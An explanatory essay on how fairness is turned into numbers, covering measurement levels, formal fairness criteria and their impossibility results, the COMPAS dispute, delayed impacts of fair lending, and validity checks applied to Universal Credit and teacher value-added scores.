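# Measuring Fairness: How Normative Concepts Become Numbers, Who Decides, and How Validity Is Checked

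## How a contested word is turned into a number

Measuring fairness means assigning numbers to how justly a decision procedure or a computer system treats people. Courts in the United States use scores for a defendant's risk of reoffending, school districts score teachers' effectiveness, and companies that build chatbots count how often their products insult particular groups. Each of these numbers represents something that can't be observed directly, so somebody had to decide what "risk" or "effectiveness" would mean and then find something countable to represent it. The same is true of fairness, a word people argued over for millennia before anyone tried to compute it. Social scientists have worked on turning such concepts into numbers for more than fifty years, and AI researchers have recently borrowed their vocabulary.

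### Height and social standing

Height is about as easy a thing to measure as there is, and even height takes some deciding. Most people understand it as the distance from the soles of the feet to the top of the head of someone standing up straight. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, ask whether hair should count, or shoes, and point out that sitting height may matter more for a person who uses a wheelchair. Once people have settled such points, they can write each reading as the true height plus an error:

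ĥ = h + ε

Averaging more readings brings the estimate closer to the true height only if the errors scatter evenly around zero. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so an analyst who relied on those figures would make an error that depends on gender.

Socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, is a *construct*, something that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. The simplest approach is to use income as a *proxy*, an observable quantity that stands in for the construct. By that measure, an artist with a large fortune but small earnings has low status. Income itself can also be measured wrongly. Jacobs and Wallach describe a case that Human Rights Watch reported, in which Universal Credit, the British benefits system, added up the wages that reached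 a claimant's account in a rolling one-month period. Somebody whose employer paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefits as a result.

*Reliability* is whether a measurement gives similar results when repeated on something that has not changed. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and argument support reading the number as a measure of the intended construct. A good bathroom scale gives very reliable readings, but they are not a valid measure of height. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree that researchers support with several kinds of evidence, not as a yes-or-no test.

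### Four levels, and one example taken through them

In *Measurement Validity*, Adcock and Collier (2001) distinguished four levels from idea to score, for political scientists who score countries on concepts such as democracy. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted the scheme to generative AI, systems that produce text or images. The *background concept* is the loose range of meanings that people attach to a word. The *systematised concept* is the explicit definition that somebody chooses from that range for a given purpose. The *measurement instrument* is the procedure that produces numbers, such as a formula, a questionnaire or a guide for annotators. Turning the definition into a procedure is called *operationalisation*. The *measurements* are the numbers themselves. Problems at a later level can also prompt changes to an earlier one. For example, a definition may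 need changing if it proves too expensive to apply.

Wallach and colleagues illustrate the levels with a measurement an AI company might want: how much text demeaning social groups a chatbot produces.

The background concept includes everything that anyone might mean by demeaning text, about any group. The company has already made a value judgment by deciding that demeaning text is worth counting ahead of, say, text that denies that a group exists.

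To reach a systematised concept, the company first picks the groups. Wallach and colleagues suggest women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Every group left off the list gets less attention, and they warn that this may reinforce existing inequities. Next comes a definition. An existing one covers text that ties a group to dehumanising or offensive ideas, or that otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity. Two careful readers could still disagree about almost any sentence under that wording, so the company has to specify what demeaning looks like in language. From research on the subject it might take a list of patterns:

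- equating a group with an animal, or calling for its members to be treated like animals
- equating a group with an object, or remarking on object-like qualities in it
- equating a group with a disease or disorder

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, draw the boundary differently, objecting that the existing definition does not fully capture how demeaning appears in language. They say demeaning text takes power from a group by setting it apart from others. Stereotyping also sets a group apart, but it presents some trait as a sign of genuine membership. They class a sentence calling bisexual people "messed up" as demeaning, and a sentence saying that gay men are not very masculine as stereotyping. Under the older, looser definition, an annotator could reasonably count both as demeaning.

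The definition must also settle how the counts combine. In the example, each pattern gets a whole number, the times it occurs in one output, and the score for that output is the plain sum:

score = n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K

where K is the number of patterns. For a set of outputs, the company adds up the scores. Plain addition looks neutral, but it gives every pattern the same weight. An output that compares a group to an animal once and to a disease twice scores 3, while an output that once urges people to treat the group like animals scores 1. Anyone who thinks the second is worse would need weights, and would have to defend them.

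The next step is to develop the measurement instrument and choose the annotators, whose readings will decide how doubtful sentences are counted. Sociolinguists are trained to spot the patterns. Members of the groups know from experience the effect certain phrases have. Crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, cost the least but may need more training. All annotators need written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, followed by pilot rounds to reveal disagreements.

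The company must still decide which outputs to examine. A random sample from ordinary use shows how often a typical user meets demeaning text, while outputs from people trying to provoke the system are more useful to engineers building safeguards. The two samples can give very different figures for the same chatbot without either being wrong. If the system has not been released, there is no record of ordinary use, so researchers increasingly simulate users, and those simulations also need checking. If the company then suppresses whatever scores high, it may also block text that a disabled user wanted, such as help writing about insults they have received.

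### Disputes about the concept and disputes about the instrument

If a disability advocate complains that the list of patterns leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational", the dispute is about the concept, and better annotators would not resolve it. A software bug that drops one pattern from the sum is a fault in the instrument. The definition may still be good, and an engineer can fix the bug quickly.

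Researchers can't tell from an odd result alone whether the definition or the instrument caused it. They can narrow down the cause by building a second instrument on the same definition, such as a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) trained to find the same patterns. If its counts differ from the annotators' counts, at least one of the two instruments is at fault. If the second instrument uses a different definition, the difference could come from either the definitions or the instruments.

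Wallach and colleagues argue that keeping the levels separate also lets more people take part in the debate. Policymakers and members of affected groups can read a definition and object to it, but few of them can do the same with scoring code. If nobody has written the definition down, outsiders can examine the choices behind it only through the instrument.

Adcock and Collier used the term validity only for whether scores capture the chosen definition, and treated the choice of definition as a separate matter. Wallach and colleagues, who adapted their scheme, apply the tests of validity to the definition as well. Under the older usage, a company could define demeaning text very narrowly, measure it faultlessly, and truthfully report a valid measurement. The broader usage seems safer for systems that affect the public.

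Many evaluators never define the concept they are measuring. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this step, systematisation, as the one that current evaluations of generative AI most often skip. Writing a definition is slow, and the result can be too loose or too tight, so it is tempting to collect crowdworkers' own impressions of examples and train a classifier on those instead. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a language model could help, using OpenAI's o3, now an old model, to define hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. For hate-based rhetoric, the expert judge gave every version 1 out of 5 for clarity, including one that the researchers had adapted from published human work. For digital empathy, the version that o3 wrote from a single prompt got 4, and the human-derived one got 2. With only one judge per concept,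 these scores are weak evidence about AI assistance, but they do suggest that people find the task hard too.

### Words that stay in dispute

The meaning of some words stays disputed however much effort goes into defining them. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher Gallie (1956) described concepts whose use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". Gallie's example is an imaginary championship in a game something like skittles. It has no points or official judges, and the champions are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, another for spin. Each team's supporters call their team the true champions, knowing that others disagree, and no general rule could decide between them.

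Gallie sets seven conditions. The word must express approval of some achievement. The achievement must have several parts, which people can rank in different orders, and it must be open to change as circumstances change. Users must recognise that others contest their use of the word, and must defend it against them. All sides must look back to a common exemplar, as the teams do to an admired way of playing, and their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved. These last two conditions are meant to rule out cases where people have merely confused two meanings.

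Social justice is one of Gallie's real examples of an essentially contested concept. Some describe it as arrangements that give deserving individuals their due, others as cooperation and a distribution of goods that secures a worthwhile life for everyone who cooperates. Jacobs and Wallach place fairness in the same class of concepts. It may not fit exactly, since a statistician and a civil rights lawyer probably don't base their ideas of fairness on the same exemplar, but Gallie conceded that none of his real examples met every condition precisely. As in those examples, each side can have respectable arguments, and more data will not end the dispute.

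Looking back on the work with Collier, Adcock still recommends that scholars justify their definitions by the goals and context of their research, and stop calling rival definitions wrong. Some critics reply that this favours the meanings that matter to the researcher over those that matter to the people under study. Adcock rejects much of that criticism. The advice is sensible for scholars, because each can publish with a different definition, but a court or a company usually applies one definition to everybody it scores.

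### What different fields mean by fairness

*This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) surveys how several disciplines use the word "fairness". Philosophers tend to connect it with what is morally right, but disagree about whether that depends on character, duties or consequences. John Rawls held that a society is fair if people would choose to live in it without knowing what position they would occupy. Luck egalitarians want outcomes to depend on people's responsible choices rather than on chance.

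Lawyers in the United States work with more specific wrongs. One is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Another is *disparate impact*, where a practice that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group more than others without a sufficient business reason. Due process, which binds the government, concerns the procedures that let people see the evidence against them, answer it and have mistakes corrected.

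When assessing fairness, social scientists look at institutions, power and the opportunities that a person's place in society opens or closes. Those who regard race as a social construct doubt that an analyst can treat it as a variable to remove or hold constant. In mathematics and computer science, by contrast, fairness is a property to prove or calculate for a defined problem. When people divide a cake, it can mean that nobody prefers another person's slice. In machine learning, it often means that approval rates or error rates are equal across groups. Mulligan and colleagues prefer to treat such formulas as checks for particular kinds of unfairness rather than as accounts of fairness as a whole.

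The same system can be fair under one of these meanings and unfair under another. A benefits agency passes one common statistical test of fairness if its software approves the same share of men and women. But a lawyer concerned with due process would still call the agency unfair if it gave rejected applicants no reasons and no way to appeal.

Something similar happened with COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores the risk that a person will be arrested again. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined its use in Broward County, Florida, and found that, among people who were not arrested again within two years, the tool had rated black arrestees high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Northpointe answered that a given score corresponded to the same risk of re-arrest regardless of race. Both statements could be true, and Mulligan and colleagues conclude that the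 two sides disagreed over what fairness requires in criminal justice, not over how the tool performed. In terms of the four levels, the two sides had systematised "fairness" in different ways. Jacobs and Wallach add that arguing in mathematical terms hides a choice between values from the people it is most likely to affect.

Both sides also considered only the scores, but a score that was fair by either definition would not have guaranteed a fair hearing. Mulligan and colleagues cite fieldwork in which probation officers changed the entries in a risk tool until it gave the result they thought was right, and in which a judge claimed not to look at the numbers.

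The next question is who makes these choices. Researchers have asked psychologists and linguists to help define what an AI evaluation should measure, but there is little work on how to involve members of the communities concerned, according to *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026). Another question is how anyone can tell whether the choices were good, since there is no true value to check the number against.

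## The view that fairness can be stated as a formal criterion

Many computer scientists start by writing fairness as an equation. A *fairness metric* is a formula that scores how fairly a system treats groups or individuals, and a formal criterion sets the required score, usually the one that indicates equality between groups. Two auditors with the same records will compute the same number, and an engineer can build the criterion into the software as a constraint. Critics can identify the term they reject in the equation, which is hard to do with a promise to treat everyone fairly. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) similarly argues that formal methods expose the assumptions behind intuitive ideas of fairness.

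Probably the best argument for stating fairness as a formal criterion is that doing so has exposed conflicts between ideas that people had endorsed together. Educational testing researchers proved one such conflict in 1971, decades before fairness in machine learning became a common concern.

### Fair tests in the 1960s and 1970s

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by employers and by organizations that receive federal funds, and people soon asked whether hiring and admissions tests broke the law. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the research that followed. In 1966 T. Anne Cleary gave the first quantitative definition of test bias. Under her definition, a test is biased for a group if a single line, fitted to all students to predict college grades from test scores, consistently predicts grades that are too high or too low for that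 group's members. Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges and found little sign of such bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT overpredicted black students' grades.

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that this approach took the outcome, here college grades, to be a flawless measure. For Thorndike, fairness depended on how an institution used the scores. The number of people it selects from each group should stand in the same ratio to the number who would succeed:

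(TP + FP) / (TP + FN) is equal for all groups

True positives (TP) are people the test selects who succeed. False positives (FP) are people it selects who fail, and false negatives (FN) are people it rejects who would have succeeded.

In the same year Richard Darlington showed that the two definitions conflict, by restating both as conditions on correlations. Write A for group membership, R for the test score and Y for the later outcome:

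- Cleary: ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) / ρ(R,Y)
- Thorndike: ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y)
- a third definition, which Darlington added: ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) × ρ(R,Y)

Suppose the outcome correlates at 0.2 with group membership and at 0.5 with the test score. The scores of a fair test must then correlate with group membership at 0.4 under Cleary's definition, 0.2 under Thorndike's and 0.1 under the third. The three definitions agree only if the test predicts perfectly or if group membership has no correlation with the outcome. Cleary's definition also has the awkward consequence that the worse a test predicts, the more strongly its scores may correlate with group membership while the test still counts as fair. Hutchinson and Mitchell believe that the restatement of Cleary's definition holds only for normally distributed variables. Darlington mentioned a fourth condition, a correlation of zero between scores and group membership,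 but did not dwell on it.

More definitions followed, including Nancy Cole's 1973 proposal that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group. Computer scientists reintroduced this idea in 2016 as equality of opportunity. By 1976 a leading journal had devoted an entire issue to the subject, but work on quantitative definitions then mostly stopped. Some researchers had concluded that they could not choose between the definitions on mathematical grounds. Robert Linn wrote that "values are implicit in the models" and needed to be addressed explicitly. Yet in 1981, without any public debate, the US employment service began ranking each test-taker only against others of the same ethnic group. Congress banned the method ten years later.

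In 2001, Cole judged that thirty years of research had produced no analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair. But the derivations from that research have lasted, and several of the formulas in use today are the same ones under new names.

### Six criteria and a worked example

A hypothetical tool flags people it predicts will be arrested again, although arrest is an imperfect stand-in for crime. It scores two groups of 1,000 people each. The *base rate*, the share of a group that has the outcome (here, being arrested again), is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. In both groups, the tool flags 70% of the people who are arrested again, and 70% of the people it flags are arrested again.

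| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 300 |
| True cases flagged | 350 | 210 |
| True cases missed | 150 | 90 |
| Others flagged wrongly | 150 | 90 |
| Others left alone | 350 | 610 |
| Share of the group flagged | 500/1,000 = 50% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 350/500 = 70% | 210/300 = 70% |
| False negative rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/300 = 30% |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = 12.9% |

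*Demographic parity* means that each group receives a given decision at the same rate. The tool flags 50% of group A and 30% of group B, so it fails this criterion. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers the criterion well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

*Error-rate balance* means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. The false negative rate is the share of true cases that the tool misses, and the false positive rate is the share of everybody else that it flags. The tool misses true cases equally often in both groups, but among people who will not be arrested again, it is more than twice as likely to flag those in group A as those in group B.

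*Predictive parity* means that the same share of flagged people in each group turns out to have the predicted outcome. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value (PPV). It is 70% in both groups, so the tool meets this criterion.

Many tools produce a score, and someone else chooses the cut-off above which people are flagged. *Calibration* requires that people with the same score, say 7, go on to have the outcome at the same rate in every group. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity once there is a cut-off. If one group's flagged members mostly score just above the cut-off and the other's mostly score far above it, flags will be right more often in the second group.

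All of these criteria compare groups, so a tool can satisfy them and still treat two nearly identical people very differently. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed *individual fairness* in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). People who are similar with respect to the task should get similar treatment:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between two people on a scale from 0 to 1, M(x) gives the probability of each possible decision for person x, and D measures how far apart two sets of these probabilities are. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points. The condition also produces demographic parity if the two groups as wholes lie close together on the same scale. But the condition depends on d, and to define d somebody has to decide which differences between applicants ought to count.

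*Counterfactual fairness* requires the decision about a person to be the same as it would have been had they belonged to another group. Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced it in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). For a person with features x in group a, and any other group a′:

P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a)

Ŷ(a′) is the prediction that the tool would have made if the person had belonged to group a′. Deleting the race column from the data is not enough to satisfy the criterion, because race may have affected a person's schooling and, through it, their test scores. The analyst needs a causal model of such effects. Kusner and colleagues regard this as a strength, since criteria based only on statistical independence cannot show how unfairness arises. But the analyst must also make further judgments. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) notes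 that the analyst must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one.

### Why the criteria conflict

No engineer could make the tool in the example pass every test. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write FPR and FNR for the two error rates. The tool flags pN(1 − FNR) true cases. For each of them it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the outcome gives Chouldechova's identity:

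FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this is 1 × 3/7 × 0.7 = 30%, and for group B it is 3/7 × 3/7 × 0.7 = 12.9%. The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the whole gap comes from the difference in base rates.

An engineer could lower group A's false positive rate to 12.9%, but the groups would then differ on another measure. If 70% of flags in group A must still be correct, the tool can catch only 30% of that group's true cases, compared with 70% of group B's. If it must still catch 70% of group A's true cases, about 84% of its flags in that group will be correct, compared with 70% in group B. A judge would then have reason to take a flag more seriously for someone in group A. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, or if the tool never flags anyone wrongly, which makes the false positive rate zero in both groups.

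*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. It uses a strict form of calibration in which, for example, 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 have the outcome. Two balance conditions require both groups to have the same average score among people who have the outcome, and the same average among people who do not. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

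The core of the proof is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. Then:

p = p·y + (1 − p)·x, so x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups while p differs, this can hold only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. These are essentially the exceptions that Darlington found for tests 45 years earlier.

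Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result applies equally to human judges and software. The researchers do not recommend which condition to give up.

### The figures behind the COMPAS dispute

The dispute over COMPAS follows the same pattern. In *Machine Bias*, ProPublica reported that 44.9% of black defendants who did not reoffend had been rated higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants (the false positive rates). Among defendants who did reoffend, 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had been rated lower risk (the false negative rates). Yet Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) reported in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that the tool's forecasts of reoffending were correct about equally often for both groups,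 63% of the time for black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* used the same data and appealed to predictive parity to reject the finding of racial bias. ProPublica replied that defendants see the matter very differently, particularly those wrongly classified as future criminals. Each side had chosen a criterion that fits one party's position. A judge who sees a score wants to know how far to trust it, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of being flagged anyway.

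Chouldechova analysed 6,150 of the Broward County defendants and found base rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those base rates, the identity gives false positive rates of about 44% and 23%, which match ProPublica's figures apart from rounding. The imbalance remained at the higher cut-off preferred by some critics, who had said that ProPublica's cut-off for "higher risk" was too low. Unequal base rates made some imbalance unavoidable at any cut-off with predictive parity, but they did not determine how it would be divided between false positives and false negatives. In the worked example, only the false positive rates differ, whereas COMPAS also missed white reoffenders far more often than black reoffenders.

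Chouldechova went on to work out what the imbalance could mean for sentences. Suppose that everyone rated high-risk gets the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is then:

(maximum − minimum) × (difference in false positive rates)

A risk score can satisfy predictive parity and still lead to longer custody for black defendants who would not reoffend than for white defendants who would not. If a low-risk rating meant no time in custody and a high-risk rating meant twelve months, the difference would be about two and a half months on average, given the false positive rates ProPublica reported.

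*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error had put too many reoffenders in the dataset, raising the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The extra reoffenders made the predictive values (the share of flags that are correct) too high. They had little effect on the false positive rate, which depends only on people who did not reoffend, or on the false negative rate, which depends only on those who did. ProPublica's main figures therefore still hold. Northpointe's claim may hold too, since it requires only that the predictive values be similar across groups.

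### Parity and the people near the cut-off

Some of the sharpest critics of parity criteria are themselves statisticians and computer scientists. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that a decision-maker should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply one cut-off to everybody. For detention before trial, they derive the cut-off from costs and benefits:

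detain if risk ≥ (cost of detaining a person) / (benefit of preventing a crime)

If preventing a violent crime does four times as much good as detaining someone does harm, the cut-off is a 25% risk. Everyone faces the same standard, but error rates will still differ between groups because they depend on how risk is spread across each whole group, not only near the cut-off. A group with more members at high risk will generally have a higher false positive rate under the same rule. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

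Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the harm that equalising false positive rates would cause in Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If courts started with a single cut-off of 25% risk for detention, the least harmful way to equalise the rates would be to lower it to 17% for white defendants and raise it to 31% for black defendants. Courts would then detain some white defendants whose risk was too low to justify it and release some black defendants whose risk was above 25%. Because victims of violent crime mostly know the offender, much of the harm from these releases would fall on black communities.

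A false positive rate can also improve for bad reasons. Suppose the police start arresting people in group A for minor drug offences, and the tool correctly rates 500 of them as low-risk. The group's false positive rate in the worked example falls from 150/500 to 150/1,000, or from 30% to 15%, although the tool treats nobody better than before. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that throwing away information about black defendants would equalise the rates in Broward County, but only once those defendants' scores were barely better than chance.

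They do not think calibration is enough either. A bank could score applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignore their income and credit history. If black and white residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, and the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy black applicants who live in poorer areas. Ignoring group membership can also be unfair. Women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a judge who read the scores at face value would treat women too harshly. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason.

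These are strong objections to parity but not to formal criteria in general, since "equal risk, equal treatment" can itself be written as a formula. That rule has weaknesses too, because it assumes that an error does the same harm whoever suffers it and that the risk estimates are right. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that arrest records may overstate black defendants' risk, especially for minor crimes, and see no easy solution.

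In an expanded version of the paper under the same title, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) considered a college that values both academic preparation and diversity. They proved that several popular criteria almost always lead to a policy that does worse on both counts than some available alternative. Some legislators have been less sceptical of such criteria. A 2019 Idaho bill, which never passed, would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite it as evidence of the formulas' influence.

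### What happens after the decision

A fairness criterion applied when a decision is made can also later hurt the group it is meant to protect. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a bank that sets a minimum credit score for each of two groups. A borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. To break even, the bank needs a repayment chance of 80% if a default costs it four times what it earns from a repaid loan, and about 91% if the ratio is ten to one. Without a fairness criterion, it would therefore lend only to borrowers whose expected scores would rise.

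Demographic parity requires a bank to lend to the same share of each group. Liu and colleagues simulated this with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default lost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, the bank met the requirement by lending to black applicants who were unlikely to repay, and the black group's average score fell. When a default lost it ten times as much, the bank lent so cautiously to everybody that the average did not fall. Equality of opportunity, which requires lending to the same share of those who would repay in each group, did not lower the average in either case. In theory it can, and under some conditions it leads to fewer loans for the disadvantaged group than having no criterion.

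The simulation is easy to overinterpret. Its model assumes that a refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged, so it leaves out any direct harm from being denied credit. Liu and colleagues also show that fairness criteria help in more cases when a bank systematically underestimates the disadvantaged group, and such underestimation is one reason people want the criteria. The work does establish that nobody can tell from the formula alone whether a criterion will help, because that depends on the bank's costs and on how well it measures applicants.

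Liu and colleagues suggest aiming directly to raise the disadvantaged group's average score, while limiting the bank's lost profit, if there is a good enough model of how loans affect borrowers. Others have tried to build long-term effects into the algorithm. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that keeps the probability of a solution with unfair long-term effects below a level the user sets. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes related methods, which estimate the delayed effect from later data and reward the algorithm for improving it.

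### The debate in 2026

Recent papers accept the impossibility results and examine their scope. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) treats unfairness as a matter of degree, on the grounds that a large imbalance in error rates is generally worse than a small one. It extends the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues to show how far a system must depart from one criterion as it comes closer to another. This is probably more useful to a regulator than a proof of impossibility, because a regulator can tolerate small violations.

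*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) questions the theorems' assumption that a group's behaviour stays the same whatever the classifier does. If people respond to how a system treats them, base rates can change too. In principle, policy could then work towards equal base rates, though that may take a long time.

Other results are less encouraging. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the analysis from particular combinations of criteria to every finite checklist. It also shows that when base rates differ, removing group information from the data before training, both overall and within each outcome class, removes everything that could help with prediction. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) derives limits from the data, the learning algorithm and the set of decision rules available to it. It measures unfairness as the ratio between two groups' rates, while most work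 uses the difference. In the worked example, the false positive rates differ by 17 points, a ratio of 2.3. Rates of 3% and 1.3% would have the same ratio but differ by less than two points, so the size of a violation depends on the formula used.

No criterion is generally accepted, and a common position now is to choose one for each use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with the same base rates of 50% and 30%, and finds that no common cut-off closes the gap in error rates. It suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads only to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a score that a doctor will interpret. The advice is sensible, but the mathematics does not determine which error matters most, and philosophers have proposed their own tests for the criteria. Supporters of formal criteria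 also still disagree about detention, where Corbett-Davies and Goel would keep a single cut-off and accept unequal false positive rates.

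## The view that fairness must be measured and validated like other constructs

Jacobs and Wallach argue that fairness metrics, and the incomes, risk scores and test results that go into them, should be validated the way psychologists validate a questionnaire. Before accepting a new anxiety questionnaire, psychologists want more than a clear scoring formula. They want evidence that the scores reflect anxiety and not, say, ambition or poor reading. Similarly, a formal fairness criterion defines what to compute, but doesn't establish that the result captures what anyone means by fairness. The usual check in machine learning is how well a system predicts data not used in training. A tool that predicted arrests perfectly would pass that check, even if nobody knew how well it predicted crime.

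### The measurement model and its errors

A *measurement model* is a set of statistical assumptions linking a construct to data. Suppose a benefits agency uses income as a proxy for socioeconomic status. The simplest model has two lines:

s = i

î = i + ε

Here s is status, i is true income, î is the income on record and ε is the error. Analysts who use the first line assume that status and income are the same thing. In the second, they usually assume that ε averages zero and is unrelated to who the person is.

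If that assumption holds, the errors disappear from comparisons between large groups. If it doesn't, they stay. For two groups, A and B:

average î(A) − average î(B) = (average i(A) − average i(B)) + (average ε(A) − average ε(B))

Suppose members of both groups earn £1,500 a month on average, but the agency records £100 too much for each member of group B. The data will show group B as £100 better off, however many records the agency collects. Members of group B will therefore receive less in benefits than members of group A with the same true income. An auditor who checks whether people with equal recorded incomes get equal benefits will find that they do, and no fairness metric computed from those records alone can reveal the error.

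In the Universal Credit case, the error depended on when an employer paid. Over a year such errors may roughly cancel, since the system counts each wage once, but claimants pay rent every month. Jacobs and Wallach note that people with irregular pay schedules were especially likely to receive much less than they were entitled to. If irregular pay is more common in one ethnic group, the errors will correlate with ethnicity even though the software holds no data on it.

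The scores that many American school districts use to rate teachers rest on a longer chain of assumptions. These *value-added models* try to isolate what a teacher contributed to pupils' progress. One widely used system, EVAAS, from the software company SAS, includes a model that can be simplified to:

y = μ + Σ wₜτₜ + ε

A pupil's test score is y, and μ is the district or state average. Each teacher t has an effect τₜ on the pupil, weighted by wₜ, the share of the pupil's teaching time in that subject. Suppose the average is 70, and a pupil spent 60% of the time with a teacher whose effect is +5 and 40% with one whose effect is −5. Leaving aside teachers from earlier years, the model predicts a score of 70 + 3 − 2 = 71. In the model, only teachers and random error can move a pupil's score away from the average. If poverty lowers scores at one school, the model can therefore attribute the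 shortfall to poor teaching.

### Reliability and seven kinds of validity evidence

Jacobs and Wallach begin with reliability over time, known as *test–retest reliability*. They cite a case from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* in which Tim Clifford, a New York City middle school teacher with more than 26 years' experience, received a value-added score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A changed score does not always mean a bad instrument, because the thing being measured may have changed, as height does when most adults age. But it is hard to imagine what such an experienced teacher could have changed to gain 90 points. The developers of Universal Credit could have run a similar test before launch by shifting the start of the one-month window and checking whether a claimant's measured income changed.

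For validity, Jacobs and Wallach combine seven kinds of evidence from political science, education and psychology.

| Kind of validity | Question for the analyst | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | People who know the subject find them absurd |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Parts are missing, irrelevant or wrongly combined |
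| Convergent | Do the scores agree with established measures of the same construct? | Large differences that nobody can justify |
| Discriminant | Do the scores stay distinct from measures of other constructs? | Correlations that the real relationship between the constructs would not explain |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict related things that were not used to build the measure? | No relationship where there should be one |
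| Hypothesis | Do the scores support what researchers already have good reason to believe? | Well-supported findings disappear |
| Consequential | What happens to people when someone uses the scores? | Effects that compromise values worth upholding |

Clifford's scores fail on face validity as well as reliability. Passing that test proves little, however, since a bad measure can still look plausible.

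Content validity has three parts. Analysts must say which meaning of a contested word they are using, choose the right inputs and combine them correctly. Value-added models rely on test scores, which leave out much of what people mean by good teaching. They also add together different teachers' effects on a pupil, which may be the wrong way to combine them. Universal Credit used a suitable input, wages, but had a bad rule for assigning them to months.

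To illustrate convergent validity, Jacobs and Wallach cite Sarah Wysocki, another teacher from O'Neil's book, who received a low value-added score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. But a new measure that exactly reproduces an old one is probably unnecessary, so the most useful new measure mostly agrees with the established one and differs for reasons its developers can defend.

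Discriminant validity also takes judgment. In the United States, a measure of socioeconomic status that did not correlate with race would be suspicious, and so would one that correlated perfectly with gender. Audrey Amrein-Beardsley and Tray Geiger found that teachers at schools with more non-white pupils, poorer pupils, English learners and pupils in special education consistently received lower EVAAS scores. Perhaps the most effective teachers avoid those schools, or perhaps the scores partly measure the pupils' circumstances. Jacobs and Wallach think it far more likely that the scores reflect social bias and inequality. That seems right given how the model works, although the correlation alone fits either explanation.

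Predictive and hypothesis validity are not clearly distinct, and some researchers merge them. If income is a good measure of status, people with low incomes should have worse health, and they generally do. Wealthy college students are an exception because they have low incomes but good health. Examining such exceptions could show an analyst that the measure leaves out wealth. Scores as erratic as Clifford's would probably support few hypotheses about effective teaching.

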